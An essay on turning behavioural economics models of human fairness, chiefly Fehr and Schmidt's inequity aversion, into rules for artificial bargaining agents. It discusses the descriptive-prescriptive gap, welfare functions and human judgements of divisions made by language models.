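# Prescriptive and Descriptive Models of Human Fairness: Turning Behavioural Findings into Rules for Artificial Agents

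## Fairness experiments, fairness models and the descriptive-prescriptive distinction

Models of human fairness describe mathematically how people share money, including how much they give away, which offers they turn down, and what they will pay to punish someone who took too much. Behavioural economists built them to explain laboratory results that contradict the standard assumption of self-interest. Some computer scientists have since wanted to use them in designing multi-agent systems, in which several programs or robots (sometimes people too) act on their own and affect each other's results. They would like the programs to treat people in ways that people accept.

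The wording for the prescriptive task comes from *Fairness in multi-agent systems* (2008), by de Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck. They discussed programs that bid in online auctions, schedule air traffic or fetch goods in a storage facility, and objected that designers typically assume such agents are perfectly rational and self-interested. They pointed out that economists already had descriptive models of fairness, which explain why and how people reach fair solutions. These models "may be used as a basis for prescriptive or computational models", which control agents to achieve "alignment with human expectations". The abstract of de Jong's doctoral thesis from the same year, also titled *Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, makes the proposal in nearly the same words.

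A formula that correctly predicts what people do with ten dollars does not establish what anyone should do. Knowing what people were doing in the experiments helps show what it would take to turn the formula into a rule.

### The games

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of simple games that people play for real money. In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, offers a split of a fixed sum, say $10. The other player, the responder, can accept the split or reject it, in which case both get nothing. A purely selfish responder accepts any positive amount, since even a cent is more than nothing. A purely selfish proposer who knows this offers one cent.

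Few people play that way. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40.4% of the sum on average and that responders rejected 16.2% of the offers. The 40% is an average of study averages, and some studies are far from it. The average offer was 26% among 21 participants in Peru and 51% among 11 in Japan. The pool is also unbalanced, since the United States supplied 28 of the 75 results, and in 64% of them the subjects were mostly students of economics or business.

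The 16% rejection rate needs even more care because it depends on what proposers offered. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), Fehr and Schmidt report that 71% of offers were between 40% and 50% of the sum, and only about 4% were below 20%. Low offers are rejected much more often than the average. *Modelling the Dynamics of Identity and Fairness in Ultimatum Game* (Chhabra, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2024) puts the rejection rate for offers of 20% or less at around half. A responder programmed to reject 16% of all offers at random would match the average but would not reject low offers more often, as people do.

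The ultimatum game also leaves the proposer's motive unclear. A proposer who offers $4 may care about fairness or may only fear a refusal. The dictator game separates these motives by removing the veto, so that one player divides the money and the other has no say. A selfish dictator keeps everything. In one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt report, about 20% of dictators did so, about 20% gave half, and the remaining 60% gave something in between. In a second experiment, about 40% gave nothing and 40% gave half. Fear of refusal therefore cannot fully explain proposers' offers, but it is clearly part of the explanation, since very many people give less or nothing once nobody can refuse.

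In the public goods game, each member of a group decides how much money to put into a shared pool. Suppose four players get $10 each, and the experimenter doubles whatever they put in and divides it equally among all four. Each dollar contributed returns 50 cents to every player, including the one who contributed it, so a purely selfish player contributes nothing, whatever the others do. If all four contribute everything, they end with $20 each, and if nobody contributes, they keep their $10. But if one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, that player ends with $25 and the others with $15 each. Economists call this a social dilemma, a situation in which each person gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does.

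In public goods games, the prediction that people act selfishly becomes fairly accurate by the final round. Many people contribute in the early rounds, but contributions then fall. Across twelve sets of results with 1,042 subjects, Fehr and Schmidt found that 73% contributed nothing in the final round. Contributions are much higher when players can pay to reduce each other's earnings after seeing who contributed. In the experiment that Fehr and Schmidt discuss, roughly 80% of subjects contributed everything in the last round of the version with punishment, though most of the same people had contributed close to nothing without it. In theory, the option to punish should change nothing, because a selfish player wouldn't pay to use it. Fehr and Schmidt note that the punishment result rests on far fewer observations than the others.

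### Inequity aversion as a formula

Fehr and Schmidt asked whether one simple assumption could cover such a mixed set of results. Their candidate was inequity aversion, a willingness to give up some payoff in order to reduce differences between one's own payoff and other people's. For two players, i and j, with money payoffs xᵢ and xⱼ, player i's utility is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ · max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ · max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

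The first term is the player's own money. The second applies only when the other player has more, and α (alpha) is the weight that the person puts on being worse off. The third applies only when the other player has less, and β (beta) is the weight on being better off. A purely selfish person has α = β = 0, and then utility is just money. For n players the formula adds up the gaps to all the others and divides by their number:

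Uᵢ = xᵢ − [αᵢ / (n − 1)] · Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − [βᵢ / (n − 1)] · Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

where each sum runs over every player j other than i. The division keeps a large group from swamping the player's interest in their own money.

Fehr and Schmidt assume that the weight β is never larger than the weight α, because people mind being behind more than being ahead. They also assume that β is at least 0 and less than 1. They consider β = 1 implausible because a person with that weight would throw away a dollar just to reduce their lead. They acknowledge that some people enjoy being ahead and so have a negative β, but leave them out because their presence hardly changes the outcome of the games. They set no upper limit on α. A person who is behind will give up one dollar if doing so costs the other player (1 + α)/α dollars. If α = 4, that amount is $1.25.

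The formula also assumes that equal payoffs are the fair outcome. Fehr and Schmidt defend this assumption for the laboratory, where subjects arrive as equals, know nothing about each other and get their roles at random. They say that in other settings, whom people compare themselves with, and against what standard, is an empirical question.

Two consequences of the formula matter for everything that others later built on it. The first concerns the responder in the ultimatum game. Set the total at 1 and let the responder's share be s, less than half. The proposer then has 1 − s, the gap is 1 − 2s, and accepting is worth s − α(1 − 2s) to the responder. Rejecting leaves both with nothing, which is worth 0. The responder therefore accepts when s is at least α(1 − 2s), and solving for s gives

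s ≥ α / (1 + 2α)

The responder refuses any offer below that share, which is the rejection threshold. De Jong and colleagues use α = 0.6 in their examples, which gives a threshold of 0.6/2.2, or 27.3%. If the total is $10, an offer of $3 leaves a gap of $4, which lowers the responder's utility by 2.4. The remaining 0.6 is better than nothing, so the responder accepts. An offer of $2 leaves a gap of $6, which lowers utility by 3.6 to −1.6, so the responder refuses. The threshold rises quickly with α at first (20% at α = 1/3, a third at α = 1) and then more slowly, approaching half without reaching it. The responder always accepts an offer of half or more.

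According to the caption of a plot in de Jong and colleagues' survey, the responder rejects an offer when the *proposer* keeps more than α/(1 + 2α). The caption is a slip, and the algebra in the text is right: the responder rejects when their own share is below this threshold. Readers who know economics correct such a slip without noticing, but an agent programmed to follow the caption with α = 0.6 would reject an even split.

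They also work out the threshold for larger groups, using a version of the game in which players take portions one after another and the last gets what is left. The worst-off player's minimum becomes α/(αn + n − 1) of the total. With three players and α = 0.6, that is 15.8%, a little under half of an equal share, compared with a little over half in the two-player game. The same α therefore makes an agent slightly more tolerant in the larger group, which is an unintended effect of the averaging.

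The second consequence concerns a dictator, who divides money with someone who cannot refuse the split. If the dictator starts with everything, each dollar given away costs the dictator one dollar and narrows the gap by two, because one side loses a dollar and the other gains it. The dictator values that narrowing at 2β dollars. A dictator with β above 0.5 therefore keeps giving until the gap closes, at half the money, while one with β below 0.5 gives nothing. At exactly 0.5, the dictator is indifferent among all amounts from nothing to half.

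The formula fails most visibly as a description in the dictator game. It allows only gifts of zero or half, but in the first dictator experiment described above, 60% of people gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt say that the data clearly refute the prediction, and suggest letting the dislike of being ahead grow more than proportionally with the gap, which would allow intermediate gifts. They kept the linear version because it is simple and handles the other games. That choice is sensible for an economist but looks worse if the formula is running an agent, because the agent would switch from giving nothing to giving half when the estimate of β moved from 0.49 to 0.51.

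In the ultimatum game, a proposer with β above 0.5 offers half, whatever the responder's threshold. One with a lower β offers exactly that threshold if they know it, and otherwise has to guess. Fehr and Schmidt calculate that against a plausible mixture of responders, even a completely selfish proposer should offer at least a third. An average offer of 40% is therefore weak evidence about how generous proposers are, and rather better evidence about what they think responders will accept.

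Inequity-averse players do not always reach an equal result. Fehr and Schmidt apply the same formula to a market in which several proposers compete for one responder, who accepts the best offer or none. The responder ends up with everything, whatever the players' α and β. No proposer can prevent inequality by offering less, so each would rather win the deal than lose it to a rival. In experiments in four countries, players reached this outcome within five or six rounds. An engineer who builds the formula into every agent sets the agents' preferences, but the outcome depends on the rules under which they interact.

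There are alternatives to this formula, including one that de Jong and colleagues propose for cases where the players differ in need or wealth. But the question of how a description can become an instruction applies to all of them.

### Descriptive, normative, prescriptive

Philosophers and economists have long distinguished what people do from what they ought to do. Bell, Raiffa and Tversky, in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making* (1988), added a third term for decision analysis, the craft of helping people with hard choices. Descriptive analysis is the study of how real people think and choose, normative analysis of how an idealised, fully rational person would choose, and prescriptive analysis of what would help real people, with their limited attention and their regrets, to choose better. They note that other writers use "normative" and "prescriptive"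 interchangeably, which causes a good deal of confusion.

One of their examples shows how the descriptive, normative and prescriptive perspectives differ. Researchers asked people to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between two treatments, one of which kills nobody at first but leaves fewer patients alive after five years. When the researchers gave the figures as survival rates, 37% chose that treatment, compared with 61% when they gave the same figures as death rates. Descriptively, this difference is a finding to explain. Normatively, it is a mistake, since the information is identical. Prescriptively, it is a practical problem for a doctor, who has to choose some wording and now knows that it will influence the patient's decision. Showing both versions together doesn't fully solve the problem, because people then answer much as they do when they see only the death rates.

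Bell and colleagues judge a descriptive model by whether it matches observed choices, a normative one by whether it is an acceptable ideal, and a prescriptive one by whether it helps people make better decisions. An argument against one kind of model therefore need not apply to the others. If half of all responders refuse a 20% offer, a theory that predicts everyone will accept is wrong as a description, but it may still be acceptable as an ideal of rational money-making.

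Their normative standard is rationality, which they define by axioms such as consistency of preferences. When people divide money, the standard can also be a moral one, such as equal shares or more for those who need more. In either case, a normative standard is a criterion for how one ought to act, whether or not anyone does, and experimental data alone cannot produce one.

"Prescriptive" has a different meaning in the 2008 papers. For Bell and colleagues, a prescription is advice that a person can think over and is free to ignore, and it succeeds if that person then decides better. For de Jong and colleagues, a prescriptive model is a mechanism that drives agents towards a cooperative or fair solution, and the agents cannot ignore it. When they gave the Fehr-Schmidt function to learning agents, they tested whether the agents found valid solutions and whether these matched the solutions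 that people reach. Matching observed behaviour is the test for a *descriptive* model. It can show that the model reproduces human behaviour accurately, but not whether anyone benefits from it.

Researchers can easily move from a behavioural finding to a mechanism in an artificial agent without noticing the step. Chhabra and colleagues give their agents a "fairness threshold", a share below which an agent perceives its allocation as unfair. They justify it by noting that players in the ultimatum game reject offers below such a threshold. That is a good reason to include a threshold in a simulation of people, but a less obvious reason to include one in a program that bargains on somebody's behalf.

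Suppose such a program has α = 0.6 and is offered $2.50 out of $10. Used descriptively, the formula predicts that a person with that α would refuse. If the normative standard is making money, the program should accept. Under a standard of equal shares the offer is unfair, but it does not obviously follow that both sides should go home with nothing. Under the 2008 proposal the program refuses, and its owner forgoes $2.50. An adviser of the kind Bell and colleagues describe would first ask the owner whether, on reflection, refusing is worth $2.50 to them. The owner might well say yes. Bell and colleagues allow that the wise prescription for some people is to carry on as they normally do, but someone must first examine how those people are doing.

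## What copying human fairness is meant to achieve, and what justifies it

Whether a bargaining program should reject $2.50 out of $10 depends on what its designer uses a model of human fairness for. The designer may use it to predict the people the program deals with, to make the program act as a person would, to define the program's objective, or to limit what the program may do while it pursues some other objective. These uses produce different offers.

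### One program, four uses

Suppose a delivery company uses a program to agree a price with independent drivers for each job. Each job leaves $100 to divide, the difference between what the customer pays and what the job costs the driver. The program offers the driver a share in whole dollars. If the driver declines, the job falls through and neither side earns anything, so this is an ultimatum game. Suppose also that the company knows how much two of its drivers dislike getting less than it does. Ana (α = 0.6) refuses anything below $27.27, and Ben (α = 0.06) refuses anything below $5.36.

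If the company uses the model for prediction, the program simply maximises profit. It offers Ana $28 and Ben only $6 because Ben will accept less. The company has to show that the predictions are accurate, including for offers made by a program, since the experiments behind the formula tested offers between people. It does not have to show that the offers are fair, and using the model this way does not make them fair.

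If the aim is imitation, the program reproduces what the company's human dispatchers used to do. Suppose they behaved like proposers in the laboratory, offering about $40 on average but with a wide spread, and drivers refused some of the low offers. A faithful copy makes those low offers too. Choosing whom to copy is already an ethical choice, so the company has to show that its dispatchers are worth copying. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, call this approach mimetic. One of their examples is a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. It behaved well because the pedestrians did, but Kim and colleagues suggest that the same method could produce a "demon wheelchair" on a crowded New York street.

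A company that uses the model as the objective gives the program the Fehr-Schmidt function to maximise, with the company's earnings as the program's own payoff. With β = 0.7 the program offers both drivers $50, but with β = 0.3 it goes back to $28 and $6, like the profit-maximiser. Whether Ben is offered $50 or $6 depends on whether β is above or below 0.5. Using the model as the objective therefore needs much more justification, because the company has to show both that a higher U means a better outcome and that it has the right β.

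When the model is used as a limit, it only stops the program from offering drivers too little. The company might set a floor of $30, the lowest offer a driver with α = 0.75 would accept, and let the program maximise profit above it. Ana and Ben would both get $30, although both would accept less. The company still has to justify the floor, but it does not have to claim that the formula ranks every possible outcome correctly.

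Researchers can easily shift from one use to another. In *Human-inspired computational fairness*, De Jong and Tuyls (2010) gave learning agents the Fehr-Schmidt function as their objective. In one simulation, with α = 0.6 and β = 0.3 for both agents, the second agent ended up with 27 out of 100. They then argue that such agents, which they describe as "just fair enough", could maximise their profit against humans "without needing to be overly fair", provided that someone first estimates the humans' α and β. This is the prediction use, and for Ben "just fair enough" comes to $6. The claim about humans is also an extrapolation, since the simulated agents only played each other.

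### The missing premise

The case for using the model as an objective rests on an argument that designers rarely write out. It goes roughly like this:

1. In experiments, people divide money as if they were maximising U.
2. The agent will divide money in situations like those experiments.
3. Therefore, the agent should maximise U.

There is a "should" in the conclusion and none in the premises. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, apply a rule from the philosopher Daniel Singer, which is that no valid argument leads from purely non-normative premises to a relevantly normative conclusion. Like many philosophers, they call the attempt to do so the naturalistic fallacy. To make the argument valid, a designer has to add something between steps 2 and 3, such as:

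2a. In situations like these, an agent should do what people do.

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, consider a premise very close to 2a, "Machines ought to reflect observed human preferences and values". They reject it on its face because most people cheat a little and whole societies have practised and condoned slavery. In their 2018 paper, they also argue that the premise defeats itself, because people do not want all the values they observe in others. By 2021 they grant that such a premise makes the argument valid, but they ask what facts justify it, which raises the same problem of getting from facts to values.

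Even if we accept premise 2a, it does not quite establish the conclusion, because it justifies copying what people do, and U is only Fehr and Schmidt's summary of that. Two formulas can fit the same experiments and still lead to different recommendations for a job with three drivers, or with one driver who badly needs the money. The word "utility" is also misleading here, because a program can score very well on U without making anybody happier. As Kim and colleagues note in discussing a similar model, a fitted utility function measures what people prefer, while utility in utilitarian ethics is something valuable in itself, such as happiness.

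The 2008 proposal sometimes comes close to asserting 2a outright. In the conference version, *Artificial agents learning human fairness*, de Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck (2008) say that transferring human motivations to agents "guarantees alignment with human expectations", while in their survey of the same year they claim only that it achieves this alignment. They also suggest adding a definition of fairness, backed by experiments with human subjects, to the measures of society's well-being that economists already use. Experiments can show which divisions people accept, but treating acceptance as a measure of well-being needs a further reason. There are better candidates for the missing premise than 2a, though.

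### If people walk away from unfair agents

The most practical candidate replaces 2a with two more modest claims: the agent should achieve what its owner built it for, and it will fail if people find it unfair. Few owners would dispute the normative claim, and the factual one is at least plausible. De Jong and colleagues warn that systems which ignore fairness "might not reach their intended goals". If drivers can work for a rival, for example, a program they find unfair will soon lose them. De Jong and Tuyls make the same point about customers, who can take their business elsewhere, but offer no data on customers who did.

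The Traveler's Dilemma is a good example of how people can earn more than perfectly rational players. Two travellers have lost identical luggage, and each separately reports a value between $2 and $100. If the reports differ, the airline pays both travellers the lower figure, plus $2 for the one who reported it and minus $2 for the other. Each traveller does best by reporting a dollar less than the other, so perfectly rational players reason their way down to the $2 minimum. People usually report something near the maximum and receive $90 or more. A program that reports $2 against a person who reports $98 receives $4.

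So an agent that ignores how people behave can do very badly. But against that same person, a program that copies people and reports $98 collects $98, while one that predicts the person's $98 and reports $97 collects $99. The argument from the owner's goals therefore supports prediction, and it supports imitation only as far as imitation happens to serve those goals. In the delivery company, it supports $28 for Ana and $6 for Ben. It would support treating Ben better only if he found out what Ana gets, he had another company to go to, or customers cared. These market conditions can change without anyone becoming more or less fair.

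### What the people think

A more ambitious possible justification is that people's views about justice help to determine what justice is. The political philosopher David Miller defends a view like this. *Who cares what the people think?* (Baderin, Busen and colleagues, 2018) is an exchange between Miller and four critics. One of the critics, Alice Baderin, uses a distinction from the political theorist Adam Swift to separate two versions of the idea. On the epistemic version, public opinion is evidence about a truth that does not depend on it, much as a watch is evidence of the time. On the constitutive version, which Miller holds, public opinion, once suitably corrected, is what makes principles of justice correct.

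His best argument is against what he calls the Armchair View, the belief that philosophers can work out justice for themselves. Philosophers who hold this view have no good explanation of why they disagree with each other, and no protection against their own biases. Checking a theory against what many people believe gives some protection.

Public opinion has supported slavery, so Miller has to correct it, but the constitutive version makes it hard to explain why anyone should correct it. Baderin uses an analogy from the philosopher David Enoch. It makes sense to keep a watch's battery charged because the watch is supposed to track the time. If the time were whatever the watch showed, the watch could not be wrong, even with a flat battery. Miller would correct people's particular judgements by appealing to the deeper principles they already hold.

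Baderin doubts that people's beliefs have this structure. In a British study of attitudes to inheritance tax, participants often began by objecting that the tax takes money from people who worked hard for it. When someone pointed out that the heirs had not worked for it, they kept the objection and looked for another reason. The judgement seems to have come before the principle. Similarly, α and β only summarise people's offers and are not deep principles behind them. A dispatcher who offers $40 does not work out the amount from β, so the weights give a designer no special grounds for correcting the offers. In *Reflective Equilibrium*, Baderin proposes using the public as a source of considered judgements about particular cases, because philosophers' answers are more likely to reflect the theories they already hold. A designer could follow her by asking people whether $6 out of $100 is a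 fair offer to Ben, instead of estimating a weight and inferring the answer.

A second difficulty is that the experiments mostly record behaviour, and what people do with their own money at stake is poor evidence of what they think is just. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, give an example involving driverless cars. In a survey, 76% of people preferred cars that save as many lives as possible in a crash, even at the passengers' expense. But their median willingness to buy such a car was 19 on a scale of 1 to 100, compared with 50 for a car that protects its passengers. The delivery company's customers may likewise believe that drivers deserve a decent share and then choose the cheapest delivery.

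Savulescu and colleagues hold that public preferences should inform policy but cannot settle it, because they include prejudices and can change with the wording of a question. Policymakers still need them because no ethical theory is generally accepted, and the theories themselves rest on the intuitions of a few philosophers. In the proposed procedure, policymakers first screen the data, checking that the respondents represent the population, understood the question, had time to think and did not answer differently when the wording changed. Deliberators then compare the remaining preferences with several serious ethical theories. They drop a preference that most of the theories reject, however popular it is, and give more weight to one that several theories support for different reasons.

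For the delivery company, the screening stage would remove much of the data, because the average laboratory offer of 40% mixes generosity with fear of refusal and many of the participants were students. At the comparison stage, the difference between Ana's offer and Ben's looks hard to defend. Savulescu and colleagues use several theories, including a simplified contractualism that favours the rule people would choose if they didn't know who they would turn out to be. Someone who might turn out to be Ben would be unlikely to choose a rule that pays him $22 less for being easygoing. Whether each of them should get $30 or $50 is much less clear. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no method for resolving conflicts between the theories, but they would give public opinion more weight in those cases. This version of the missing premise seems the most defensible so far, but it supports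 using human judgements after a good deal of work, and only indirectly supports copying human behaviour.

### Principles before data

Kim and colleagues draw a stricter conclusion from the gap between "is" and "ought". They hold that ethical principles must first be justified by argument, and that observations of people should be used only to establish the facts those principles make relevant. They argue that screening for "unbiased" people does not remove the need for a prior principle, because the designer already needs one to recognise bias.

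One of their principles, generalisation, shows how this works. An agent's reasons for an action must be consistent with everyone who has the same reasons acting in the same way. In their 2018 paper the example is a person who steals a watch from an open display. Let C₁(a) mean that agent a would like an item in a shop, C₂(a) that a can get away with stealing it, and A(a) that a steals it. The theft is ethical only if

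◇ₐ P( C₁(a) ∧ C₂(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x ( C₁(x) ∧ C₂(x) ⇒ₓ A(x) ) )

Here P means "it is physically possible that", ◇ₐ means "a can rationally believe that", and ⇒ₓ means that x takes the reasons on the left to justify the action on the right. In words, a must be able to rationally believe that a could steal the watch and get away with it if everybody with the same reasons stole too. A rational person can't believe that, because shops would lock up their watches. Whether the principle's condition holds therefore depends on facts about shops and thieves.

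The offer of $6 to Ben passes this test. The company's reasons are that it wants to keep as much as possible and that Ben will accept. If every company with those reasons made offers like this, the Fehr-Schmidt formula predicts that Ben would still accept, since his decision depends only on the split in front of him. Passing does not make the offer ethical, because Kim and colleagues treat the test as one of three necessary conditions, along with maximising utility and respecting autonomy. But those two do not obviously rule out the offer either, since the total is $100 however it is divided and Ben consents freely. A rule about fair shares would have to come from somewhere else. The 2018 paper comments favourably on a mathematical model that combines total utility with John Rawls's idea of doing as well as possible for whoever is worst off, and a principle like that would raise Ben's share.

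Kim and colleagues are right that a designer needs a normative premise and can't derive it from the data. This does not settle which premise to choose, however, and they state that they are not trying to defend the particular principles they chose. Someone has to make that choice, and it is hard to see why the considered judgements of the people affected should count for nothing in it. The strict view and the procedure of Savulescu and colleagues are closer in practice than they sound, since both would reject a rule that only reproduced observed offers.

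### The alternative: a welfare function

A designer who starts from principles can express them as a welfare function, a formula that turns everyone's payoffs into a single score for the group. The utilitarian score is the average payoff, and the egalitarian score is the lowest payoff. The Nash product multiplies the payoffs, so it increases with both a larger total and a more even division. When two people divide $100, the utilitarian score is the same for every accepted split, while the other two scores are highest at $50 each.

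De Jong and Tuyls apply the Nash product to a public goods game with two players. Each has $10 to contribute, and contributions are multiplied by 1.5. If both keep their money, neither gains anything and the product is 0. If one contributes, the pool becomes $15 and each receives $7.50, so the contributor loses $2.50 and the other gains $7.50. The Nash product normally takes no negative numbers, so they set the loss to zero, and the product is again 0. If both contribute, each gains $5 and the product is 25. The product is therefore highest, as it should be, when both contribute. De Jong and Tuyls nonetheless prefer mechanisms that people use, such as paying to punish an unfair player or refusing to deal with them again, and they give four reasons.

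One reason to copy human fairness is that the designer may not control every agent. In an open system, other people's programs may ignore a welfare function or exploit the agents that follow it, but punishment reduces what even a selfish program gains from exploitation. This is a real advantage, but it depends on the designer setting up an environment in which every agent can be punished. A designer with that much power could also fine agents according to a welfare function. The reason therefore supports having some form of enforcement but does not settle which standard to enforce.

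Their next reason is computational. Two players with two actions each produce four combinations to score, ten players produce 1,024, and continuous contributions make the number infinite. Decentralised agents that learn from their own rewards avoid searching through them. This matters a lot in a large scheduling problem but little in the public goods game, where full contribution is obviously best. However, the Fehr-Schmidt function compares an agent's reward with everyone else's, so de Jong and Tuyls have to assume that each agent knows those rewards. They also concede that the approach won't suit every social dilemma. The Traveler's Dilemma, for instance, offers no way to punish anyone.

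Their third objection is that there are too many welfare functions to choose from. One family scores a group by the payoff of its k-th worst-off member. In their two-player game, k = 1 ranks mutual contribution highest, but k = 2 ranks the outcome in which one player exploits the other highest, because the better-off player then gets $7.50 instead of $5. The Nash product has a similar weakness that they do not mention. If the score counts the money players finish with instead of their gains, mutual contribution still wins with 15 × 15 = 225. But one-sided contribution then scores 7.5 × 17.5 = 131.25 and beats mutual refusal, which scores 100, whereas the two tie when the score counts gains. The choice of function therefore does need care. They say designers can choose among human mechanisms intuitively, guided by the mechanisms' observed effects on behaviour. But the effect of punishment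 on contributions shows that punishment works, not that the result is fair. Elsewhere in the paper they write that the agents' own utility function "has to be selected with care", so designers who copy human mechanisms still have to make a difficult choice of function.

Finally, De Jong and Tuyls note that a welfare function identifies a good outcome without showing simple agents how to reach it, whereas punishment gives each agent an immediate reason to cooperate. This is probably their best engineering argument. But a designer may well want both, since a welfare function provides a standard and punishment is a mechanism for meeting it. De Jong and Tuyls seem to use both. When they assess their agents in the public goods game, they call an average contribution of about 9 out of 10 good because 10 "would be desired". If human behaviour were the standard, 9 would be too high, because the agents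 they modelled on people start at around 7.

In the delivery company, a program that maximises the egalitarian score or the Nash product pays Ana and Ben $50 each. De Jong and Tuyls regard an even split as "possibly overly altruistic" compared with what people do. That may be so from the company's side, but calling a division too generous requires a normative standard.

### Which human tendencies to leave out

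An agent that copies people also copies behaviour that no designer would choose. Four tendencies deserve attention because experimenters have measured them and they affect how people divide money.

Envy is the hardest to remove, because α already includes it. An agent with α = 0.6 that has less than its counterpart will give up $1 of its owner's money to destroy $2.67 of the counterpart's, even if the counterpart was merely lucky. People do this too. *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2001) reports that a majority of subjects paid to destroy other subjects' money when given the chance. Refusing a low offer at least discourages low offers, but destroying a lucky stranger's winnings helps nobody. The same α produces both behaviours, but a designer can separate them by letting the agent refuse offers and giving it no other way to reduce anyone's earnings.

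People with a stake in an outcome tend to judge fairness in their own favour, which is a problem for any standard based on their judgements. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, describe an experiment in which pairs of subjects read the same file on a road-accident lawsuit and then tried to settle it, one as plaintiff and one as defendant. Plaintiffs thought a fair settlement was far higher than defendants did. When subjects knew their roles before reading the file, 28% of pairs failed to agree, compared with 6% when they learned their roles only afterwards. If the company bases its fairness standard on dispatchers' judgements and the drivers' programs use a standard based on drivers' judgements, deals that would benefit both sides will fall through.

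People also avoid finding out whether their choices hurt others. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) gave dictators a choice between $6 for themselves with $1 for the other person, and $5 each. About three quarters chose the equal split. Other dictators saw only their own payoffs, but could reveal the other person's for free by clicking a button. Nearly half didn't click, and where the payoffs were the same as before, fewer than four in ten chose the equal split. A program that imitates dispatchers might learn never to check how a job affects the driver. A rule should require it to check, at least when the information is free.

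In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran public goods games with punishment in 16 groups of participants around the world. In some groups, people punished high contributors as much as low ones, sometimes enough to cancel the benefit that punishment usually brings. An agent that imitated those participants would do the same. An agent that maximised the Fehr-Schmidt function would not, because high contributors end up with less than the others, and paying to reduce their earnings further would widen the gap. Anyone who chooses this function is therefore selecting which human behaviour to copy, perhaps without noticing.

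Kim and colleagues observe that people do not want all the values they see in others. This suggests a rough way to sort such tendencies: a designer can ask whether people would accept the tendency from someone dealing with *them*. Few would accept being punished for generosity, or a counterpart who refuses to look at the harm done. The test is less helpful with the refusal of low offers, because the person who made the offer naturally resents it. In that case, the designer has to ask what the refusal achieves.

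### What α means for a program

α measures how much it bothers a person to have less than somebody else. The delivery program has no such reaction and no earnings of its own. De Jong and Tuyls write that an agent "feels exploited" when its utility falls below what it would get by staying out of the interaction. In their simulations, α is a weight the designer picked, and feeling exploited is a comparison between two numbers that feeds into the agent's learning rule.

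The weight α can still describe a person outside the program. When the company predicts Ana's behaviour, α describes Ana, and the company can check it against her refusals. When a program bargains for an owner, α may describe the owner, who can confirm or correct it.

The parameter α can also become a bargaining tactic. Suppose Ana has a program that accepts or refuses offers for her, and the company's program can read its settings and makes the lowest offer that Ana's program will accept. With α = 0.6 she gets $28, with α = 1 she gets $34, and with α = 10 she gets $48. She does best with the highest α that the company will believe, however she feels about inequality, so the α she chooses no longer describes her preferences.

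The Fehr-Schmidt function cannot guide a program that divides money between other people and keeps none. Suppose the program divides $100 between Ana and Ben. The function needs a payoff for the program itself, and the obvious number to enter is zero. The amounts by which Ana and Ben are ahead of the program then total $100 however it divides the money, so with three parties its utility is always −50α. The function assigns the same utility to $50 each as to everything for Ana, and for any α above zero it gives a higher utility to throwing the money away. To build a program for this task, a designer needs to know how people judge a division when none of the money is theirs.

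## Which human evidence to collect: choices, judgements or instructions

A designer can study how people judge a division of other people's money, what they do with their own money, or how they instruct a machine to act for them. These judgements, choices and instructions don't all lead to the same rule. In the dictator experiments that Fehr and Schmidt report, only a minority of dictators gave half. When researchers ask people how appropriate each possible gift is, half gets the highest rating. An agent that copied the choices would often keep more than half of the money, while an agent that followed the judgements would always split it evenly.

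### What people judge appropriate

Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, measured how socially appropriate people consider decisions made by humans and by large language models. In their first experiment, 1,153 people in the UK rated all eleven ways of dividing £10 in whole pounds between a dictator and a recipient. Half read that a person made the division, and the other half read that the person had delegated it to a language model. They used a four-point scale from very socially inappropriate (−1) to very socially appropriate (+1), with adjacent ratings two thirds of a point apart.

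Participants could earn an extra 50 pence if their rating of one randomly chosen split matched the most common rating in their group. The economists Krupka and Weber developed this method, which pays people for knowing the norm. The ratings are therefore guesses about what others will answer. Someone who thinks £4 is fine but expects most people to disapprove of it has an incentive to report disapproval. This makes the method good at finding a shared standard but less good at finding out what individuals believe.

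The even split received the highest average rating whether a person or a language model divided the money. But participants rated the language model lower than the person for every gift from £0 to £7. The gap was widest at £4, at 0.21 points, or about a third of a step. It was nearly as wide (0.20) for the even split, and a designer can't close that gap by choosing a different amount to give. Participants seem to object partly to delegating the decision at all. Nearly twice as many participants considered giving away the whole £10 most appropriate when the dictator was a language model as when it was a person.

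In the second experiment, 1,505 people in the United States rated refusals in the ultimatum game. Their ratings did not differ reliably between refusals by a person and refusals by a language model answering on somebody's behalf. People therefore probably object no more to a program turning down $2.50 for its owner than to the owner turning it down. When a language model made the offer, participants found refusal more appropriate overall than when a person made it, but the difference was only reliable for offers of more than half the money. The experiment did not find that people approve more strongly of refusing a machine's low offers, though a designer who read only the overall result might conclude that they do.

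Niszczota and Antoniou did not test for a single most appropriate response to an offer, because past research suggests there is no clear norm for responders. So judgements about what is appropriate give a fairly definite rule for dividing money but a much weaker one for refusing an offer.

Choices and judgements can also work together. To explain why people follow norms, Niszczota and Antoniou borrow a simple utility function from earlier work:

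uᵢ = xᵢ − γᵢ(cᵢ − c\*)² if cᵢ < c\*, and uᵢ = xᵢ otherwise

Here xᵢ is the person's money, cᵢ is how much they give or cooperate, c\* is what the norm requires, and γᵢ (gamma) is how strongly they want to comply. Suppose a dictator has £10 and the norm is to give £5. Giving c leaves 10 − c, so the dictator maximises 10 − c − γ(5 − c)², and the best gift is 5 − 1/(2γ). That is £4 when γ = 0.5, £3 when γ = 0.25, and nothing when γ is 0.1 or less.

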